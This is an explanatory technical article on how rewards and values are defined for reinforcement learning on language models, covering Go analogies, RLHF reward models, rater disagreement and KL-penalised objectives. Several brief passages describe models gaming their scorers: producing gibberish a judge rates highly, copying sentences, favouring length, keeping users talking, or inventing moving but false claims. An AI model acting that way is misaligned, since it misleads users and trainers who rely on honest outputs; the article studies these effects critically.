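# Defining reward and value signals for language models when a text has no final outcome

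## Text generation as a decision problem without a final result

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, takes actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The agent is not given the correct actions, whereas in supervised learning the training data contain the correct output for every case and the program learns to reproduce it.

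A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in a very large body of existing text, which is close to supervised learning. They apply reinforcement learning later. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, date its first large-scale use on language models to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built in 2022 to follow users' instructions. At the reinforcement learning stage, the evidence about quality usually concerns a whole response, such as whether the final answer was right, whether the program passed its tests, or which of two replies a person preferred. Reinforcement learning can use this evidence directly, but next-token training cannot, because the evidence does not identify which token should have come next.

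Reinforcement learning needs a reward. In games such as Go, where these methods became well known, the reward can come from who wins. A letter, a poem or a piece of advice has no such result, so anyone who wants to train a language model on these texts must first decide what counts as reward and how to value an unfinished text.

### Go, where the rules supply the result

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and the rules determine who has won when play stops. The position on the board is the *state*, and the move a player makes is the *action*. A *policy* assigns a probability to each possible action in a state. An *episode* is one complete game. The reward is zero on every move until the end, when it is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

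AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat professional Go players, shows how much one can build on a single number, the result of a game. The essay *Planning in LLMs* reviews the AlphaGo papers with language models in mind. DeepMind first trained a policy network to predict the next move in a collection of expert games, which the essay likens to predicting the next token in internet text. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself and received +1 or −1 at the end of each game. Without looking ahead, the resulting network won 85% of its games against Pachi, a Go program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

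DeepMind also wanted a second network to predict the winner from a position in the middle of a game. When trained only on complete games, this network overfitted, doing well on the games it had seen and badly on new ones. So DeepMind generated 30 million distinct positions and had the policy play each one out against itself to the end, which gave every position a label because every game of Go has a result.

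The theory needs a few definitions. Number the actions in an episode from 1 to $T$, and write $s_t$ for the state before action $a_t$ and $r_t$ for the reward that follows it. The *return* from step $t$ is the sum of all rewards from there on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{T-t} r_T$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the *discount factor*. Below 1, it makes a later reward count for less than an earlier one. The *value* of a state is the return to expect from it if a given policy $\pi$ makes all the remaining choices, and the *action value* $Q$ is the same expectation with the first action already chosen:

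$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \text{ starting from } s\,], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[\,G_t \text{ starting from } s \text{ with action } a\,]$$

The *advantage* of an action is the difference between the two:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

In Go, with no discounting and no draws, value is the chance of winning on another scale. If a player wins from a position with probability $p$, the position's value is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. If the policy wins 60% of games from a position, the position has value 0.2. A move after which it wins 70% has action value 0.4, so its advantage is +0.2. Even in a nearly lost position, a move has a positive advantage if it raises the policy's chance of winning.

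Training uses the advantage because a large return may owe nothing to the action that preceded it. As Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, put it in their account of the method, what matters is whether the action did better than the policy typically does from the same state. The rule for updating the policy's parameters $\theta$, the policy gradient, is then

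$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} A_t\, \nabla_\theta \ell_t\Big]$$

where $J$ is the expected return that training tries to raise, $A_t$ is the advantage of action $a_t$, and $\ell_t$ is the logarithm of the probability that the policy gives this action in state $s_t$. Actions with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less so, each in proportion to its size. Subtracting the value of the state does not bias the result: the probabilities of all possible actions must sum to one, so a quantity that is the same for every action pushes in directions that cancel on average. It does make the estimates much less noisy.

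### The same parts in text

Both surveys carry these definitions over to language models in nearly the same way.

| Term | Go | Text |
|---|---|---|
| State | The position on the board | The prompt $x$ and all tokens so far, $s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$ |
| Action | A move | The next token, $y_t$ |
| Transition | The move, then the opponent's reply | The chosen token joins the end of the text |
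| Policy | A probability for each legal move | The language model itself, $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)$ |
| Episode | One game | Usually one response, up to the stop token or a length limit |
| Reward | +1 or −1 from the rules | Whatever number the trainer assigns |

A language model has far more options at each step than a Go player. A Go board has 361 points, while Yang and colleagues give the vocabulary of Llama 3, a model from Meta, as 128,000 tokens. Text is simpler in another respect, because the token a model appends fully determines the next state, whereas the next position a Go player faces also depends on her opponent's move. The only randomness in text generation comes from the policy's own sampling.

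This has a useful consequence. Since an action leads to one next state and no other, its action value is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the longer text, and the advantage becomes

$$A^\pi(s_t, y_t) = r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)$$

This holds exactly in text, but only on average in Go, where the opponent has yet to reply. If $\gamma = 1$ and no reward arrives before the end, the advantage of any token before the last is the value of the text up to and including that token minus the value of the text before it. Correct values for every unfinished text would therefore reveal what each token contributed, which is why so much effort goes into critics, the networks that estimate these values.

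Trainers usually set $\gamma$ to 1. Discounting is necessary when an episode may go on forever, because the return could otherwise be infinite, but a response always ends. Discounting would also teach the policy to be brief, whether or not brevity suited the prompt. If a response of $T$ tokens earns a single reward of 1 at its end, the return from the first token is $\gamma^{T-1}$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, that is about 0.61 for a response of 50 tokens and 0.14 for one of 200. Yang and colleagues suggest that trainers might use this effect on purpose as a light control on length, and note that few have tried.

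### What the stop token leaves open

The way a language model generates text determines the states, actions and transitions in this scheme, but it doesn't provide a reward, so the reward has to be defined separately.

A language model ends its response by emitting a special stop token, which is an action like any other. The policy chooses when to emit it, and so decides how long the episode lasts. A Go player can end a game at will only by resigning, which counts as a loss, but a language model can stop after three words or three thousand, and the fact that it stopped does not indicate how good the text is. A trainer who wants the stopping point to affect the reward has to add a rule. ThinkPrune, one of several length-control methods that Yang and colleagues review, gives zero reward to any response that exceeds a set number of tokens and lowers the limit from one training round to the next.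 This trains the model to write shorter responses but cannot distinguish good short answers from bad ones, so ThinkPrune relies on a separate correctness check for that.

Unlike a stop token, the end of a Go game provides a *terminal outcome*, a result fixed by the task itself that determines how well the episode went. A reward that arrives last is not necessarily a terminal outcome. Shen and colleagues describe a common practice in which the final token receives the whole score for a response, and earlier tokens receive only a penalty for departing from the original model. The score may come from a program that compares the model's number with the right number, or from a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons to score responses. The arithmetic of training is the same in both cases, but only the comparison with the right number reports an outcome, while the reward model estimates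 what people would have preferred.

Some text does have a final outcome. An answer to 37 times 12 is correct only if it is 444, and a sorting function either passes or fails a set of tests. Researchers call rewards based on such checks verifiable rewards, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made training on them popular. These results are less conclusive than a win at Go, because a chain of reasoning can contain two errors that cancel, and a program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover. Yang and colleagues make the general point that rewarding only the final answer can leave a model right for the wrong reasons. Still, the check gives the same result whoever runs it, and a trainer can run it a million times.

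A poem offers no such check. Two careful readers may disagree about it after finishing it, and a third reader's opinion would not settle the matter. If a model advises someone on whether to take a job, the right choice may become clear in five years, but by then many other things will have affected the outcome, and the trainer will not be there to record it. An open conversation often has no aim to measure it against. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all the reward functions in their survey serve either tasks with checkable answers or tasks that reduce to a preference between two responses. They list rewards for open-ended work among the unsolved problems, and observe that human annotators also disagree substantially about such work.

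### Token, response or conversation

Part of the difficulty is that text does not determine where an episode ends. One option is to end the episode after every token. Next-token prediction amounts to this, since it scores each token separately by the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the source. Each prediction then has a correct answer, but correct only means matching the source, so if the source was spiteful or false, the correct token continues the spite or falsehood.

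Most reinforcement learning on language models ends the episode when the response ends. This is convenient because a person or a program can score a complete response. One can also treat the entire response as a single action, so that unfinished text is never a state and needs no value.

For many uses, treating the whole conversation as an episode would represent the task more faithfully than treating each response as one. A tutor's question may look unhelpful by itself but turn out to be the best part of the lesson three exchanges later. In a conversation, however, the user's messages become part of the state, and because the model does not choose them, transitions are no longer deterministic. Shen and colleagues describe the same extension for models that use software tools over many turns, and list delayed feedback among its drawbacks. The size of an action is also open to choice. *Planning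 in LLMs* describes a 2017 blog post that treated full dialogue turns, drawn from a prepared set, as actions, and notes that with models that can write anything, one can use tokens instead. A conversation scored at its end has a longer horizon than a single response, but it still has no terminal outcome unless the people in it had a definite goal and either reached it or failed to.

### Looking for an analogue of winning

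Some observers noticed the gap before reinforcement learning became routine for language models. In a 2020 web discussion of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, one participant asked whether AlphaGo's methods could work on it. The commenter reasoned that GPT already resembled AlphaGo's policy network but lacked a value network and an equivalent of winning and losing on which to base an evaluation.

The commenter then sketched a procedure in which the model would receive a task description, such as a poem in the style of E. E. Cummings about a romance between the cryptographers Alice and Bob. The model would generate continuations and search among them as AlphaGo searched among moves. A value network would evaluate each continuation against the task description, and these evaluations would be used to update the policy. A separate output of the network, "is done", would determine when to stop. Human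 readers would score each completed work on "good so far", to train the value network, and on "is a completed work", to train the stopping decision.

Nobody in the discussion ran the experiment, but the sketch improves on the bare mapping to text by treating whether a work is finished and whether it is good as separate questions. Its weak point is the phrase "good so far", which describes how a reader would judge the lines already written. The value of half a poem, in the technical sense, is the expected quality of the whole poem if a particular policy writes the rest, so a fine opening has a low value under a policy that reliably ruins its endings. The sketch also sends only completed works to the readers, which leaves open how the value network would learn about incomplete ones. It uses a reader's score in place of the missing outcome, and nearly every later method also substitutes a judgement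 of some kind.

A reply posted under *Planning in LLMs* further questions the analogy with Go. AlphaGo's successors could improve through self-play because a Go simulator fully captures the game, so more computation yields more true information about it. The reply predicts that a language model trained from scratch only on another model's feedback would find some peculiar gibberish that the other model happens to score highly, and would learn little else. On this view, it is unclear what "game" a language model plays. The argument is a conjecture about an extreme case, and it applies much less to a model that has already learned from human text or that trains on checkable problems. Still, it makes clear that a substitute for winning must provide information about quality that the policy cannot fake by exploiting the scorer.

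### A condolence note

In a small example, a prompt asks for a one-sentence condolence note to someone whose father has died, and the model can write only three replies. Each reply's probability comes from the reference model, which is the model before reinforcement learning.

| Reply | Text | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | I am sorry for your loss | 0.6 |
| B | I am here whenever you want to talk | 0.3 |
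| C | Your father spoke of you with pride every day | 0.1 |

Reply C may be untrue. The model never met the father.

A real model would take eight or ten steps to write any of these sentences, but here we count the first word as one action and the rest of the sentence, including the stop token, as another. The model therefore begins with "I" with probability 0.9 and with "Your" with probability 0.1. After "I", it continues to A with probability 2/3 and to B with probability 1/3. After "Your", it always continues to C.

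Let $R_A$, $R_B$ and $R_C$ be the rewards for the finished notes, with $\gamma = 1$ and no reward after the first word. The values of the three unfinished texts follow at once:

$$V(\text{prompt}) = 0.6R_A + 0.3R_B + 0.1R_C$$

$$V(\text{"I"}) = \tfrac{2}{3}R_A + \tfrac{1}{3}R_B, \qquad V(\text{"Your"}) = R_C$$

Only the three rewards are still undefined. If a trainer gives a reward of 1 to any complete, grammatical sentence, every value is 1, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing. A second trainer, who wants a note that feels personal, might give 1 to C and 0 to the other two. The prompt then has a value of 0.1, and the first word "Your" has an advantage of 1 − 0.1 = +0.9. A third trainer, who won't reward a claim that the model cannot verify, gives 1 to A and B and 0 to C. The prompt then has a value of 0.9, and "Your" has an advantage of 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. Training therefore makes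 "Your" more likely under the second trainer's rewards and less likely under the third's, and the prompt and notes give no basis for deciding which trainer is right.

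## Reward models trained on human comparisons

The three trainers in the condolence example each chose the rewards themselves. A trainer can instead show other people many pairs of notes, ask which note in each pair is better, and fit a reward model to their answers. The model can then score notes nobody has judged. Researchers call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

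Raters compare responses because people struggle to score them on a scale. In early experiments for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues asked people for absolute scores and found that they could not make fine distinctions consistently. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

### From a choice to a score

The trainer takes a prompt, samples two responses from the language model and shows both to a rater, who picks one. After collecting thousands of these choices, the trainer builds the reward model, usually from a copy of the language model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the standard design, in which a small added layer turns the network's internal state at the last token into a single number.

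To fit that number to choices, the trainer needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

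Chess ratings work in the same way, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, point out: the difference between two players' Elo ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other. Training chooses the parameters $\theta$ of the scorer to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

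where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ the one she rejected.

Suppose the fitted rewards for the condolence notes A, B and C are 0, 1 and 2. Then the predicted probability that a rater prefers B to A is σ(1), or 73%, and the probability that a rater prefers C to A is σ(2), or 88%. When a rater picks C over A, the loss is about 0.13 and training slightly widens the gap between their rewards. When a rater picks A over C, the loss is about 2.13 and training narrows the gap, with a gradient about seven times as large. The gradients cancel when raters pick C in about 88 of every 100 comparisons with A.

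The fitted scorer then supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. Its score goes to the last token, and earlier tokens receive only the KL penalty for departing from the reference model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used this method to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the condolence prompt has a value of 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. The first word "Your", which always leads to C, has an advantage of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so training makes it more likely. These raters agreed with the trainer who wanted a note that feels personal.

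### What comparisons leave undetermined

A scorer that gave the three notes 100, 101 and 102 would predict exactly the same choices and have exactly the same loss. The trainer could add any number $c(x)$ to the scores, a different one for each prompt, because it cancels:

$$\sigma\big([r(x,y_1)+c(x)] - [r(x,y_2)+c(x)]\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

A reward model's score has no natural zero, and comparing scores across prompts doesn't mean much because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. If a condolence note scores 2 and a soup recipe scores 5, nothing in the data supports the conclusion that the recipe is better.

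Adding the same constant to every reward does not affect the policy update. For example, adding 100 to all three rewards raises the value of the prompt to 100.5 but leaves the advantage of "Your" at +1.5. The constant matters when someone uses the score for another purpose, such as discarding responses that score below a threshold.

Developers choose the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did the same with answers written by their raters in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. But this shifts every score in the dataset by the same constant, so it doesn't remove the arbitrary offsets between prompts that the network learned.

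A gap of 1 between two scores means that raters choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. The gap therefore measures how reliably raters choose that response, which is not necessarily how much better it is. If every rater notices a misspelt name and every rater notices a dangerous instruction, both faults produce a very large gap. When raters are unanimous, no finite gap fits best, because widening the gap always lowers the loss further.

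Theorists call a reward *identifiable* from a kind of data if unlimited data of that kind would determine which behaviour is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which the reward is not identifiable from comparisons. A safe action earns 0, and a risky one earns either a prize or −10, with equal chances. The risky action is better on average if the prize is 11, and the safe one is better if the prize is 9. But raters who never err and who judge outcomes by their reward rank the three outcomes identically in both cases, so their choices cannot show which action is better. Some inconsistency among raters is therefore useful, because it is the only evidence in comparisons of outcomes of how much better one outcome is than another.

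A learned reward that applies to each step can also fail when episodes vary in length. Knox and colleagues consider a task in which an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step's reward leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, but the agent now gains 1 point per step and maximizes its reward by never reaching the goal. Language models mostly avoid this problem because they receive one score per response, so an added constant affects short and long answers equally. But if a trainer learned a separate reward for each token from clips of equal length, an arbitrary constant could determine whether the model rambled.

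### From robot clips to InstructGPT

Christiano and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds to choose between them. To predict each choice, the researchers summed a learned reward over each clip and put the two sums into the Bradley-Terry formula. They also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

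Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-2. Their raters picked the best of four texts, which were either continuations in a requested style or summaries. The style results were good, but the summarisers became what the researchers called "smart copiers", copying whole sentences from the source. Copying is an easy way to keep a summary accurate, and some raters used it as a quick check for accuracy.

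Stiennon and colleagues wanted raters to reward what the researchers valued, so they wrote detailed instructions, answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement throughout. Two years later, Ouyang and colleagues moved from summaries to prompts from OpenAI's customers. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. Shuffling all the pairs together made the reward model overfit because pairs from the same prompt overlap heavily, so the team trained on all the pairs from a prompt at once.

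| Study | Human judgements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | 700 comparisons in the simulated-robot experiments | Formula assumes 10% random answers |
| Ziegler and colleagues | 5,000 for style, 60,000 for summaries | Authors with each other: about 60%. Authors with raters: 38% on sentiment, 46% on Reddit summaries. Chance: 25% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | 64,832 comparisons | Raters with researchers: 77%. Researchers with each other: 73%. Chance: 50% |
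| Ouyang and colleagues | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | Raters who supplied training data: 72.6% with each other. Other raters: 77.3% |

Ziegler's percentages look worst partly because raters chose among four options, which leaves more room to disagree. But researchers who had designed the summarisation task together still disagreed on about a quarter of pairs. Training raters more would probably not remove all of this disagreement, because many of the pairs are close and some have no right answer.

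Disagreement between raters also limits how accurate any reward model can be. If two raters agree on 73% of pairs, the best possible predictor of a single rater's choice is right between 73% and 84% of the time. The limit is 84% if every pair is equally contentious, and 73% if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models were right 72.4% of the time, about as often as another rater would be.

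Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward models on altered summaries to see what affected the scores, which accuracy alone does not show. When they swapped who did what in a summary, the larger model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. It did much worse when someone had improved a summary by shortening it, scoring the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time. Training a policy on this model therefore favors longer summaries, apart from any gain in quality.

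The method nevertheless worked well enough to become standard. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. When the two models were the same size, raters chose InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

### Reward models in 2025 and 2026

The design has changed little since then. In his 2025 textbook (print edition 2026), Lambert still presents the Bradley-Terry scorer as the default and says that developers commonly train it for a single pass over the data to avoid overfitting. For Llama 2, Meta added a term to the loss that required a wider gap between scores when raters had a strong preference, then dropped it in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. The Starling models used a formula for the probability of a whole ranking, which reduces to Bradley-Terry when there are only two responses. Many developers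 now also use a language model to compare responses, though Lambert notes that such judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on tests of reward-model quality.

Those tests became a separate area of research from 2024. The first benchmark, RewardBench, provided a shared set of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The usual measure is how often a reward model scores the better response higher, which suits comparison data because it requires only an ordering of responses to the same prompt. RewardBench 2 followed in 2025. More specialised benchmarks include RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle differences and to style, M-RewardBench, which covers many languages, and reWordBench, which tests whether scores hold up when the inputs are transformed. Others cover images and agents that operate computers. These benchmarks measure whether a reward model favours correct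 answers when the answers are known, but on open-ended prompts they measure agreement with whoever built the benchmark, so it is again unclear what the score represents.

### Whether raters judge results or decisions

The Bradley-Terry formula turns scores into choices, but it does not specify what raters are weighing. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters add up the rewards inside each clip, a sum called the *partial return*. Knox and colleagues think people rarely judge this way. They describe two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall but has not yet hit it. In the second, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the reward, so the first clip has the higher partial return, but Knox and colleagues expect most people to prefer the second.

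Their alternative is *regret*, the amount by which a stretch of behaviour falls short of the best possible. Let $V^*(s)$ be the value of a state if an optimal policy takes over from there. For a segment that runs from state $s_0$ to state $s_k$ without any randomness,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_k)\Big)$$

and the rater's choice follows the Bradley-Terry formula with negative regret in place of the score. Suppose a tutoring model can hand a pupil the solution, for a reward of 2 and nothing further to gain, or ask a question, for a reward of 1 now and 3 more if the rest of the lesson goes as well as it can. The best total is 4, so the question has a regret of 0 and the solution a regret of 2. A rater who weighs only the rewards within the turn picks the solution 73% of the time. One who weighs regret picks the question 88% of the time.

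Knox and colleagues prove that if people choose by regret, unlimited comparisons identify a reward with the right optimal behaviour, whereas they may not if people choose by partial return. They also asked people on a crowdsourcing site to compare clips of an agent making deliveries on a grid. Regret predicted these choices better than partial return did and led to better policies. The evidence is good for the grid, where the best route is easy to see. But the regret model assumes that raters can recognise good play, as the researchers acknowledge, and a rater who has never taught may not recognise the better move in a lesson.

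This dispute doesn't matter for single responses, because comparing their regrets amounts to comparing their rewards. Both responses start from the same prompt, so $V^*(s_0)$ is the same for both. Both end at a stop token, after which no more reward is possible, so $V^*(s_k)$ is zero. Since each token also fully determines the next state, the regrets can differ only through the rewards.

Developers of chat models have typically trained each reply as if the conversation ended there, even when it continues. This looks like a mistake if the reward model's score is a reward, because rewards are supposed to be added up over later turns. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to justify the practice. If raters judge regret, the reward model learns an approximation of the *optimal advantage*, which is how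 far each reply falls short of the best available one once later consequences count. Choosing the highest-scoring reply at every turn is then correct, without adding up scores over later turns.

The main reply to the critics is that the code is the same on either reading. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that partial return remains attractive because it makes learning a reward simpler, and that the usual way of training language models can be derived from either assumption. The interpretation matters if a developer adds the scores up over a conversation. Since the data do not fix a zero, typical replies might all score above it, and the model would then score higher in total by keeping the user talking. Knox and colleagues saw a related effect in small grid worlds, where they compared using the learned function as a reward with acting on it directly.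 The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and a bias towards or away from ending the episode correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of those 75.

### Pooling raters who want different things

The discussion so far has assumed that a single reward explains everyone's choices. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what a reward model learns when choices also depend on *hidden context*, which is information the model isn't given, such as who the rater is or which quality she focused on. They prove that the fitted scores then rank responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average success against all the others.

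The reason is visible in the loss. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores satisfy, for every response $y$,

$$\sum_{y' \neq y} \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big) = \sum_{y' \neq y} P(y \text{ beats } y')$$

The left side is the total success predicted by a response's score, and the right side is its total success in the data. So a response that wins more often overall must receive a higher score, regardless of the result of any particular pairing.

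Suppose 60% of raters like a personal touch and rank the condolence notes C, B, A. The other 40% object to the claim about the father and rank them B, A, C. B then beats A every time, and C beats each of the others 60% of the time. Adding up each note's win rates gives B 1.4, C 1.2 and A 0.4. The scorer ranks B first, although most raters prefer C to B. The fitted scores are about 0 for A, 1.55 for B and 1.24 for C, which predict that B beats C 58% of the time, compared with 40% in the data.

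B may be an acceptable winner, since nobody ranks it last, but the result depends on which notes were in the pool. If the policy never wrote A, raters would compare only B and C, and C would win. Raters can also manipulate the result, as Siththaranjan and colleagues warn. If the first group falsely ranked B last, the totals would be C 1.2, A 1.0 and B 0.8, and C, the note that group wanted, would win.

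Comparisons also don't record how strongly raters feel. Suppose raters compare only A and C, and 60% find C better by 1 point while 40% find it worse by 10, because its invented memory of a dead parent appals them. C is worse by 3.4 points on average, but if each rater always picks the note she prefers, C still wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single number, with a wide range indicating disagreement. They report that this method detects hidden context in data for chat models, and that using it makes the resulting models harder to trick into harmful answers. A trainer could also record which rater made each choice and fit separate scores for separate groups. Someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each group, but the decision would be explicit.

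How much this matters depends on the raters. Ouyang and colleagues split theirs into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% on raters from the training groups and only slightly lower, 69.6%, on the held-out group, which suggests that the groups had similar preferences. However, all the raters had passed the same screening test, and this comparison would barely have detected a disagreement present within every group, like the one over note C.

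### Whether preference is the right target

Raters may prefer note C without knowing whether it is true, because they see only a prompt and two notes and can't tell from these whether the father ever spoke of his child with pride. If C moves them more, they choose it, and the reward model learns to give warm, specific claims a high score.

RLHF improves truthfulness where raters can check the answer. On tasks where the answer should use only information given in the prompt, Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The raters had the source text for these tasks, but they would have no such text for checking a claim about someone's father. The instructions given to raters also matter. During training, the team told them to put helpfulness to the user first, and only in the final evaluations to put truthfulness and harmlessness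 first.

Better-informed raters would address that difficulty, but Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to preferences as the target even then. They argue that a preference leaves out the reasons behind it, that some values may not be comparable on one scale, and that the theory of rational choice does not specify which preferences are acceptable. They propose that developers align a system with standards appropriate to its social role, which the people affected should negotiate and agree on. An assistant that drafts condolence notes might then have a duty not to invent memories, even if many raters enjoyed reading them.

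One reply is that developers have never trained reward models simply on what raters happen to like. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to someone who cannot read it, and trained their raters to apply that definition. Ouyang and colleagues say their procedure fits the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers, and do not claim that it captures human values. When raters follow written instructions, they judge which response better meets a standard, and the Bradley-Terry model applies to their choices in the same way. A negotiated standard would also need such judgements, since somebody has to decide whether a note complies.

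This answers part of the objection, because instructions can set a standard. A rule against unverifiable claims would push C below A if raters applied it. But the reward model still combines everything into one score, so enough warmth can make up for a small invention, which a duty not to invent would not allow. Raters can also apply the rule only to inventions they notice. The claim about the father is hard to miss in a one-sentence note, but a made-up dosage in a two-page answer about a drug looks much like a real one.

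## The penalised objective, its optimum and its limits

The reward model fitted to the raters' choices scores the condolence notes 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. Suppose training does nothing except raise the average score of what the policy writes. For a prompt $x$, that average is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

The average score is weighted by the policy's probabilities, so it reaches its maximum only when the policy gives all its probability to C, the highest-scoring response. The best policy therefore answers the prompt with C every time. This result doesn't depend on the reference model's probabilities or the size of C's lead. The best policy would be the same if C scored 1.001 and B scored 1.

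Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this *distribution collapse* and stress that a faulty reward is not the cause. Even if the scores captured people's preferences perfectly and C were the best note, any probability given to the second-best text would still lower the objective, yet few people would want a model that can write only C. They cite studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which training on reward alone made the output less fluent, less varied and more repetitive.

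Korbak and colleagues argue that a spread of probabilities is useful even for tasks such as translation, where a user may want only the single best output. The spread shows how uncertain the model is, and a procedure that draws on many samples, such as taking the most common answer to a question, often gives a better result than the single most probable text.

### The penalty and the policy it favours

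The usual remedy is to charge the policy for departing from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The charge is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A policy that always writes C, which the reference model writes a tenth of the time, is log 10 or 2.3 nats away. The penalised objective is

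$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where the weight $\beta$ sets the price of each nat in units of reward. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm in the penalty is a sum over tokens and a trainer can charge it one token at a time.

This objective has an exact optimum, which takes only a few lines to find. Putting both terms inside one logarithm gives

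$$J_\beta(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator looks like a probability distribution but doesn't add up to 1. Let $Z(x)$ be its sum over all possible responses, and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

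The policy now appears only in the last term. Since a divergence is never negative, the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

For the condolence notes with $\beta = 1$, the reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are multiplied by 1, 2.72 and 7.39. The products add up to 2.15, and dividing each one by this sum gives the second row of the table.

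| Penalty weight | A | B | C | Average reward | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 |

With Bradley-Terry rewards and $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds by the raters' odds. A is 6 times as likely as C under the reference model, and raters prefer C to A by 7.39 to 1, so the optimal policy makes C 7.39 / 6 = 1.23 times as likely as A. A smaller $\beta$ exaggerates the raters' preference, and at $\beta = 0.5$ the policy uses the square of their odds.

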